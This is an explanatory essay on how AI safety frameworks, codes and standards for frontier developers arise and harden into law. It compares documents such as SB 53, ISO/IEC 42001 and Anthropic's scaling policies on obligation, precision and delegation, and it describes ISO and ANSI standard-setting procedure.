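# How safety standards and certification for AI developers emerge and become binding

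## What counts as a standard, a code and a certificate

AI safety standards are written rules about how companies should build, test and release artificial intelligence systems. Most of the rules for the most powerful systems began inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies at first decided for themselves what to test for and what to do about the results. Governments, standards bodies and the developers have since turned some of these internal rules into shared pledges, published standards and, in a few places, law. A rule can change a great deal in the process, or hardly at all. The words "standard", "code" and "certified" cause much confusion because people apply them to documents that differ widely in how binding they are.

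### What frontier developers do for safety

Before a release, a developer tests whether its new model can do dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some of this testing is red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weak points. The developer then adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests and watches for misuse. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model. Finally, it publishes the tests and their results in a report that the industry usually calls a system card.

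The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is an early inventory of this work, published days before the first international AI Safety Summit. It has nine entries, six of which many leading companies had already committed to in July 2023. The first entry, "responsible capability scaling", is the idea behind the frontier safety framework, which is a company's own published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it.

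A company worried about cyberattacks might set its framework's threshold at a model that can break into a well-defended practice network without human help. It then tests every new model against that network. If a model gets in, the company may release it only with tighter access and closer monitoring, and only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If those safeguards are not ready, the company pauses. The UK government advised developers to define thresholds precisely enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested a lower buffer threshold, so that developers have time to prepare before a fast-improving model reaches the dangerous one. But it conceded that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably, so even a careful framework leaves some decisions to the judgement of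 the company, which can also rewrite the framework.

### From a practice to a law

One safety measure, testing by outsiders before release, can pass through most of the forms that a rule may take.

A practice is something a company does, such as giving an independent group early access to its model. The practice becomes a norm when developers expect it of one another and criticise a company that skips it, even if nobody has written it down. A principle is a written statement of a value or an aim. For example, "AI should be safe" is a reason to test, but it does not specify who should do the testing or when.

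A standard is a written set of requirements or guidance for repeated use, approved by a recognised body. A standard for outside testing, for example, would specify who counts as independent, how much access testers get and what their report must contain. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an essay on AI safety standards that predates the EU's AI Act, cite the US government's definition, the "common and repeated use" of rules for products, processes and management systems. They also stress that a standards body is meant to work by consensus, with open participation, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A company's internal "standards" have not gone through this process, so they are standards only in a loose sense. In legal theory, by contrast, a "standard" is a deliberately general instruction, such as "do not drive recklessly", while a "rule" is precise, such as a speed limit. A technical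 standard is usually closer to a set of rules in this legal sense.

A code of practice spells out how to meet a general duty, and officials usually draft it with the organisations it will apply to. For example, the EU's code for general-purpose AI models accompanies duties in the AI Act. Unlike a standard, a code in this sense cannot exist without a duty behind it. Legislatures and authorised agencies make laws, which courts can enforce whether or not a company agreed to them.

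These forms can overlap. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, American lawmakers often refer to an existing standard in a statute, while the EU tends to pass a generally worded law first and then have standards bodies supply the detail. In the American case, the standard's wording may stay the same when it becomes compulsory.

An audit examines a company's claims, controls or systems against stated criteria, and its findings can be unfavourable. Certification is a third party's written statement that an organisation, product or process meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial, so it applies to the certifier and not to the AI developer. An outside group that probes a model for whatever dangers it can find, without stated criteria, has tested the model but not audited it, and it cannot certify the model without a standard.

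Many certificates are based on a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how its product performs. A developer could legitimately hold such a certificate and still release a dangerous model.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Labels, then, are a poor guide to how much a document binds anyone. A better one comes from the study of treaties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed that three properties make an arrangement between states more or less like law:

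- **Obligation**: the parties are legally bound, so that others can judge their conduct by legal rules and procedures.
- **Precision**: the rules define unambiguously what conduct they require, allow or forbid.
- **Delegation**: third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and perhaps to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. For example, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but gives third parties almost no authority. Obligation ranges from an unconditional duty to an explicit denial of any intent to be bound, with escape clauses and phrases such as "endeavour to" creating weaker duties in between. When they had to rank arrangements, Abbott and colleagues gave obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision, but they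 warned against treating the result as a strict order.

The scales are designed not to measure how strict a rule's content is or whether anyone obeys it. A non-binding declaration and a treaty can contain the same words. If the definition included obedience, nobody could use it to ask whether harder rules produce more obedience.

The properties also interact. A vague rule can become exact over time as a strong court decides cases under it. The US Sherman Act, which bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade", worked this way, and Abbott and colleagues count such arrangements as nearly equal to fully precise law. Without a court or agency, the actors a vague rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. Precision can also limit the power of third parties. At the 1998 conference that set up the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime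 because it did not want the court to have broad authority.

Abbott and colleagues built the scale for international law, and it fits AI companies imperfectly. Courts with real power over states are rare, but within a country a binding law normally comes with courts and agencies, so high obligation and high delegation tend to occur together.

### Five documents on the three scales

The scale is easiest to grasp in use. A rough placement of five current documents would be:

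| Document | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House Principles | Low | Low | Low |
| White House accord | Low | Mixed | Low |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Low | High, on processes | Moderate, if a company seeks a certificate |
| EN 18286 | Low alone, with legal effect once cited | High, on processes | Moderate, through the law behind it |
| SB 53 | High | Mixed | High |

The Dumfries House Principles are the softest of the five. They grew out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks and published it on 4 December. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) says the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia,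 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

Under the ten principles, AI is an engine of human progress and must serve people and the environment. Caution at the frontier is common sense. Power over AI should be accountable, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The last two principles concern fulfilling work and wider access to education.

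The principles are very probably not binding. The launch text, published in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), disclaims any aim to prescribe a regulatory system and instead offers values and limits for judging choices. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the companies as signatories and calls the binding nature of their commitment "unclear". According to Constantin, Ditchley itself says only that people from these companies took part. Whether a company signed would matter to a campaigner who wanted to hold it to the text, but a signature would not make a statement of values enforceable.

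The principles are mostly imprecise, though some of the "practical implications" under each heading are more specific. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an unsigned explainer that draws on Politico's reporting, gives one example: people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions on health, justice, education and security. An outsider could check that, at least roughly. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line that would be much harder to check, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", because somebody has to decide what is proportionate and what was foreseeable. The principles leave that to the companies, since by Thesis9's account no organisation checks whether they comply.

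Parties to a non-binding instrument cannot go to court over it, but Abbott and colleagues point out that they can still make moral claims and use political remedies. Thesis9 expects much the same of these principles, since a journalist or regulator could quote them back at a company that builds a system with no route to a human appeal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but argued that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

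The White House accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 between the US government and six technology companies, has become more precise but no more obligatory. On 3 December the parties set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The dates are precise, but "will aim" weakens the commitment, and the internal controls are to cover "critical areas", which could mean many things. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but reports no known consequence for missing them. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord itself nonbinding, which fits better. Delegation also stays low, because an auditor hired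 by the company it monitors has no evident authority to rule on what the accord means.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI, is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. Its requirements are precise enough for an auditor to check one by one, but they cover processes and set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Abbott and colleagues rated technical standards in general as low on delegation. That rating seems too low when a company seeks certification, because an outside certifier then decides whether the company conforms.

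EN 18286, a European standard on quality management under the AI Act, resembles it in form but is tied to a binding law. If the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities accept that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The company may still comply in another way, since the legal duty comes from the Act, which regulators and courts apply.

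California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, comes closest to the opposite case, an obligatory text with imprecise parts. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties in court. Some provisions are exact, such as the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the law lets each developer choose its own capability thresholds, which are the central part of any framework. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a purer example. It is a binding treaty, but most of its commitments are so general that Abbott and colleagues call the language "hortatory".

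### Why "hardening" can mislead

Writers on regulation say that a practice hardens when it becomes more obligatory, more precise and more open to checking by others. The ozone rules hardened when the Montreal Protocol set detailed, binding limits two years after a vague convention. Abbott and colleagues took no position on whether rules generally harden, although the term suggests that they do, and their examples include rules that did not. The rules on whaling kept about the same legal force while their content changed. Exchange-rate rules softened when a fixed system under agreed rules gave way to a floating one.

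A harder rule is not necessarily a safer one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 changes nothing, while a vague instruction to drive slowly might bring them down to 40. An AI framework with an exact test score as its threshold could have the same defect, because it permits everything just below the score. Hard rules are also slow to change, which is a serious problem for a technology whose dangers shift within months. O'Keefe and colleagues count slowness and a bias towards uniformity among the drawbacks of standards, even though standards bodies can usually move faster than regulators.

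*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) found that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms of law. Where the parties dispute the underlying values, a soft agreement may be the only realistic one. These reasons don't justify a vague promise that only its author interprets. But there is a tradeoff between how ambitious a commitment is and how binding it is. SB 53 brings that tradeoff into developers' own frameworks, because a developer that must by law follow the framework it publishes has a reason to promise only what it is sure it can do.

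## How separate company practices become shared ones

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and SB 53 now makes them compulsory for some developers. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. An early comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covered only these three companies.

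By then governments had taken up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. Four more companies joined later. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The December update of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

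The total may have risen since, because California's law took effect in January 2026. The existing documents also change quickly. Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists six signatories that had agreed to the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. Three are Chinese (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), and the others are Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices.

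In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed a set of AI Safety Commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed Chinese industry association. The commitments cover red teaming, data security and transparency, so they overlap with Western developers' promises. But a company can sign a pledge without publishing any procedure for carrying it out, and the three Chinese signatories from Seoul had still not published one at the end of 2025.

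### Pressure, imitation and professional networks

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, may help explain why a dozen companies ended up with the same kind of document. It describes three channels, coercive, mimetic and normative, through which organisations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. All three plausibly operate among AI developers, though the evidence for each is uneven.

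Coercive pressure comes from organisations that a company depends on, above all the state, and it can be informal. The Seoul pledge is the main early example. The companies signed it, and more than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline. It is reasonable to infer from the timing that the pledge caused companies to publish, but the pressure can't have been very strong if six signatories had published nothing by the end of the year. Laws in California, New York and the EU now apply legal coercion.

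Mimetic convergence occurs when companies that are unsure what works copy a peer that seems to know. Anthropic wanted others to copy its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the post introducing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) recalls hoping for a "race to the top" and claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. The order of publication is on record, although Google DeepMind's framework took eight months to appear. The evidence that Anthropic influenced the other companies is mainly its own account, and it has an interest in the claim. However, thezvi, a critic of Anthropic, accepts the claim in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The frameworks may instead be similar because they all drew on METR, which had proposed the concept first.

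Normative convergence works through professions. People who train together, change employers or advise several companies come to see the same practices as the proper ones. METR is the best documented example. After proposing the concept and comparing the results, METR (2025) released a template framework that any developer may copy. METR based it mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on its own list of common elements, so some companies' existing practices helped shape a model for others. It is unclear whether any company has used the template. Shared tests are another documented example. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists results for three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models on the same simulated attack on a corporate network. The effect of staff moves is harder to assess. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and probably took some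 common ideas about risk with them, but that is an inference from their careers.

### Shared headings and shared contents

METR's December 2025 comparison identified nine elements and counted how many of the twelve frameworks included each one:

| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
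| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

This is a lot of agreement for documents that mostly did not exist two years earlier. But the counts measure whether a company addresses a subject, and they are a poor guide to how demanding its rule is. For instance, a company gets credit for accountability if it says it intends to set up oversight. METR warns that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially.

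Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, yet METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. This doesn't prove that they broke their promise, because a company can define intolerable risk in some other way. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic and Nvidia had conditions for halting development but not deployment.

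The frameworks differ in the risks they cover. Google DeepMind's covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models. Cohere's includes malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Companies that cover the same risk may also measure it against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

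A second comparison used international risk management standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo published in October by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta mainly with ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI.

Under these standards, an organisation first defines what it means by risk and sets criteria for judging it. It then identifies risks, analyses how likely and severe they are, compares the results with its criteria and decides what to do. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks skip several of these steps or leave them implicit. A company typically names a capability that triggers safeguards without explaining why it chose that threshold or how test results relate to the likelihood of harm. Most frameworks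 are also vague about whether the people in charge will have enough staff and money.

Responsibility is an example of a shared heading. The standards place it with top management and separate the people who manage risk from those who oversee them. Every framework in the memo assigns responsibility, but the roles differ. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and Microsoft relies on its executive officers. The companies also differ in how precisely they define these roles. Some of the variation is sensible, since AI is nearly all of Anthropic's business and only part of Microsoft's.

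Ziosi and colleagues also found gaps in the standards, which are abstract, slow to change (ISO reviews its standards every five years) and designed before general-purpose AI. Some frameworks include channels for reporting serious incidents and stress tests by outsiders, which the general standards hardly cover. They therefore recommend using parts of each to improve the other. Bengio and colleagues point out that a variety of approaches makes coordination harder but may reveal which ones work best, and a field that converges early could settle on a bad threshold.

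### Turning three thresholds into one

Anterola and colleagues tried to get from shared headings to shared contents. By harmonisation they mean a common minimum, or floor, together with a common way of measuring it, which leaves each company free to be stricter. Their clearest result concerns automated AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than the defences against them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for this, in different terms:

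| Company and version | Condition | Speed-up | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Overall AI progress at twice the rate expected without significant AI help, plausibly because of automated research | 2 times | One year |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "A generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 | 5 times | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model has sped up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Not stated | Not stated |

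Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can imply the same lead over the old trend. Under Anthropic's, a company moves at twice the old rate for a year, so it makes two years' progress and ends up one year ahead. Under OpenAI's, it moves at five times the old rate for several months. If "several months" means three, it makes fifteen months' progress and also ends up one year ahead. For the leads to be equal, progress in 2024, OpenAI's baseline, must also have run at the same rate as in Anthropic's longer baseline period.

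OpenAI's threshold requires the same lead in a quarter of the time, so only a more capable model would trigger it. That makes it the least demanding of the numerical thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues adopt it as the floor. Under this floor, a model crosses the threshold when it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible with this, but only because "substantially" is so vague.

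To make the floor measurable, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many separate benchmarks. If *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date, the rate of progress between two of a company's leading models is

*r* = (*C*_new − *C*_old) / (*t*_new − *t*_old).

The company has crossed the floor if *r* is at least five times *r₀* and the two models are at least three months apart. The period used to calculate *r₀* has to stay fixed. If it moved to include the latest data, steady acceleration would keep raising *r₀*, and models might never appear to break the trend.

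Anterola and colleagues tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 with a score of 161. Its immediate predecessor was too recent, so they compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 134 days earlier. Scores rose at about 43.6 points a year between the two models, compared with a baseline of about 16.4 from two earlier Claude models. Progress was therefore 2.66 times the trend, well below the rule's threshold of five. To reach it, Mythos would have needed a gain of about 30 points instead of 16. The 2.66 figure covers only four and a half months and doesn't show how much of the acceleration AI caused, but it exceeds the factor of two in Anthropic's own threshold. A regulator that replaced Anthropic's rule with the common floor would therefore loosen the requirement.

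An auditor who wanted to apply the floor would need evidence that companies do not routinely publish:

- **Comparable scores.** Anthropic calculated its figures from its own selection of benchmarks, so they don't match Epoch's public index, and Anterola and colleagues had to read them off a chart. An auditor would also want the same testing software and computing budget for each model.
- **Internal dates.** A company could avoid crossing the floor by delaying a release. The date that matters is when its own researchers could first use the model.
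- **Causes.** Progress might jump because the company bought more computing power. Data on computing use, and on how well models do at AI research tasks, would help to separate this from automation.

Even with all this evidence, the floor would trigger late. The jump in a model's score reflects work done before the model existed, so any speed-up the model causes will show only in its successors' scores. Anterola and colleagues present this as a reason for every company to accept the floor, since it is unlikely to declare a crossing too early, but the delay is also a reason not to rely on the floor as a warning.

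Biological weapons are a harder case, although the companies' wording is more similar. All three have a lower threshold that refers, roughly, to helping people of modest skill or resources build a weapon. Anterola and colleagues still couldn't derive a floor, because no current test is at once difficult enough for the best models, accepted across companies, and broad enough to cover every step from the idea to the release of a biological agent.

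### Does a weaker rule pull the others down?

The usual argument for a shared minimum standard is that companies will weaken their own standards without one. Safeguards take time and money, and they protect the public less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. When thresholds are hard to compare, a company can set a weak one and still claim to be as careful as its competitors. Stricter companies then face pressure to weaken their own thresholds.

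The companies accept part of this. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind warns that its framework will be effective only if other developers provide similar protection. Under its own framework, OpenAI considers "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds to what already exists. This is a sensible measure of one company's contribution to harm, but as rivals release more dangerous models, each further release adds less marginal risk and becomes easier to justify.

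Differences between companies' thresholds do affect how their models are treated. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack on a corporate network in two out of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" for cyber risk and introduced extra safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six out of ten attempts, but the result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which no longer had a cyber category. The argument starts from this situation, but the example doesn't show the next step, in which OpenAI weakens its own rule to keep up.

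Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 is a better test, because the company had an unusually strict rule and relaxed it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 dropped it. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

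Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it argued that this would go against the policy's purpose.

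The blogger thezvi responded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments good enough. He added that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some outsiders had understood the pledge as a firm promise. Dropping a promise under pressure makes a company's next one less credible. Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals that it describes as "nonbinding" and grades itself on.

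Version 3.0 is mostly weaker on the scales of obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation fell when Anthropic dropped the pledge. Precision fell too, because the cyber category disappeared and, as Anterola and colleagues note of a later version, the policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would cross the biological threshold. Delegation rose a little, because Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must submit it to outside reviewers in some circumstances. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), since April the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which provides independent oversight, can also request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

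This case partly fits the argument about weaker rules. The second and third reasons, along with the condition that Semafor reported, show that Anthropic found a burdensome promise hard to keep when nobody else was bound by it. Its first reason has little to do with competitors, since the tests would have been just as ambiguous if Anthropic had been the only AI company. Anthropic also didn't blame a particular rival for having a laxer framework. The case is good evidence that a strict rule is hard to sustain without a shared one, but weaker evidence that one company's low threshold leads another to lower its own.

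By contrast, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying its next big training run from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News). No incident had forced the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial loss when only a few months separate the leading American companies. The company's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

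Anthropic's self-imposed six-week delay in training its latest model shows that a developer can hold back without a pledge that obliges it to, which a simple race to the bottom would not predict. But such a delay is much easier to accept than an open-ended promise to stop until safeguards are good enough, and Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had also halted the rollout of its own newest model two months earlier, so the delay is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if its closest rival were pressing ahead.

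## How a standards body turns a practice into a standard

Anterola and colleagues derived a common minimum for one threshold on their own, and no company has to accept it. A standards body could do the same work with companies, governments and outside experts. Its answer would have more authority because everyone would have known the procedure in advance and had a chance to object, but the procedure usually takes years.

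### From proposal to publication at ISO

Most international AI standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations. Only countries vote, with one vote each, so a company that wants to influence the result joins its own country's committee, which decides how the country votes and which experts it sends. Countries join an ISO/IEC committee as participating members, which must vote, or as observers, which may comment.

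Suppose the United States wanted an international standard on testing by outsiders before a model's release. Under ISO's general rules, the project would go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Usual period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A country or other authorised body submits a topic and outline | Two-thirds of participating members that vote; in a large committee, five must also supply experts | 12-week ballot |
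| Working draft | Experts write the text | Agreement in the working group | Often a year or more |
| Committee draft | Countries comment on the text | Consensus in the committee | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry ballot | All national members may vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final ballot | Members vote yes or no on the finished text | The same as for the enquiry ballot | 8 weeks |
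| Publication | ISO and IEC edit and issue the standard | No vote | Weeks |
| Periodic review | Members confirm, revise or withdraw the standard | Majority of participating members that vote | At least every five years |

Most of the argument happens in the drafting stages. The working group would have to settle who counts as an independent tester and how much access testers get. Its members come from companies, universities and governments, but they act as individual experts, not as delegates of their countries. Countries present their positions in comments on the committee draft, and the group has to deal with each comment. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. A determined minority can therefore delay a draft for a long time, although it has no formal veto.

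A draft can win two-thirds of participating members' votes in the enquiry ballot and still fail, because no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If thirty participating members vote and nobody else does, twenty votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the ten against exceed the one-quarter limit. The draft needs twenty-three votes in favour to pass. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count. A draft that passes without needing technical changes can skip the final ballot.

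ISO gives its projects 18, 24 or 36 months, and says that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from its first version to version 3.4 in slightly less than three years.

### The American rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that represents the United States at ISO. It mostly leaves the writing of standards to the more than 240 bodies it accredits. A body that wants its text to become an American National Standard must follow ANSI's rules on openness, balance and appeals.

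Openness means that anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, whether or not they belong to the organisation. The body must first announce each project. ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026), a weekly bulletin, prints these notices with the reason for each project, the people it affects and the "interest categories" on the committee. Interested parties have 30 days to respond, and the draft later goes out for public comment.

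Under ANSI's usual test for balance, no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on other committees. But each standards body draws up its own categories. In one June 2026 issue, ANSI's notice for a safety standard on industrial rip saws listed eleven categories, including insurers, labour and testing laboratories, while a standard on electronic images of bank cheques had three. A committee writing frontier AI safety standards would limit AI companies to a third of the seats if it put them all in one category. If it separated model developers, cloud providers and business users, companies with much the same commercial interests could fill several categories.

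Finally, the committee has to consider every objection and reply to it. A participant who still thinks the process was unfair can appeal, first within the body and then to ANSI. These appeals concern procedure, so someone who objects only that a safety threshold is too weak would probably lose.

ISO's rules protect countries more than interest groups. Its voting rules balance the influence of countries, and only national members can appeal. A civil society group could join an American committee directly, but at ISO it would need a national member, or an organisation with liaison status, to take up its case.

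### SC 42 and the management standard

The international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in Beijing in 2018. It has about forty voting member countries, including the United States, China, India, Germany and Rwanda, and ANSI runs its secretariat. Its working groups cover vocabulary, data, trustworthiness, uses of AI and computational methods. It has published a common terminology, guidance on risk management, and technical documents on topics like bias and the robustness of neural networks.

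With such a wide membership, forty countries can agree more easily on what "AI system" means than on how much help with a biological weapon is too much. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares possible groupings of countries on speed of response, legitimacy and expertise, with SC 42 as the globally inclusive model. It rates a smaller grouping, the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. It describes that grouping as best suited to standards that reflect a shared appetite for risk, such as safety thresholds for frontier models.

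ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in December 2023, avoids the question of how much risk is too much. According to TechTarget's *Compare AI risk management frameworks from NIST and beyond*, it resembles ISO 27001, the standard for information security management, and ISO 9001, the one for quality management. Clauses 1 to 3 give its scope, references and definitions. The requirements follow:

| Part | What the organisation must do |
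|---|---|
| Clause 4, context | Decide which of its AI activities the system covers, and whose needs and which laws matter |
| Clause 5, leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| Clause 6, planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess and treat risks and the effects on people and society, and set objectives |
| Clause 7, support | Provide resources, competent staff, communication and records |
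| Clause 8, operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments regularly and after significant changes |
| Clause 9, performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and report to top management |
| Clause 10, improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving the system |
| Annex A, controls | Compare its safeguards with 38 listed controls and justify any it leaves out |

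The controls in Annex A cover areas such as data quality, documentation, incident reporting and suppliers. A company doesn't conform to the standard, and can fail an audit, if nobody is responsible for a known risk or if managers never see the test results.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the most important decision, how much risk to accept, to the company. Two developers might each find that their model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. One has strict risk criteria and withholds its model. The other has looser criteria, so it records why it considers the risk acceptable, adds some monitoring and releases the model. Both can conform to the standard if they followed their own procedures. An auditor could object if the second developer had ignored its criteria, but would have much less basis for objecting to the criteria themselves. It would be hard for the standard to require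 a biology test because it applies to a retailer with a customer service chatbot as well as to OpenAI.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is closer to a product requirement. It ties risk thresholds to a model's measured performance and recommends doing much of the risk work before the final training run, when changes are easier to make. That approach depends on tests that people trust. According to White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, OECD economist Luis Aranda made this point at a 2026 conference on AI standards, saying that standards "tell you what good looks like" without telling you how to measure it.

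The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has started a testing programme that runs models on data they have never seen. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (ANSI, 2026), and would not show whether a model can help build a weapon.

### A standard for frontier AI

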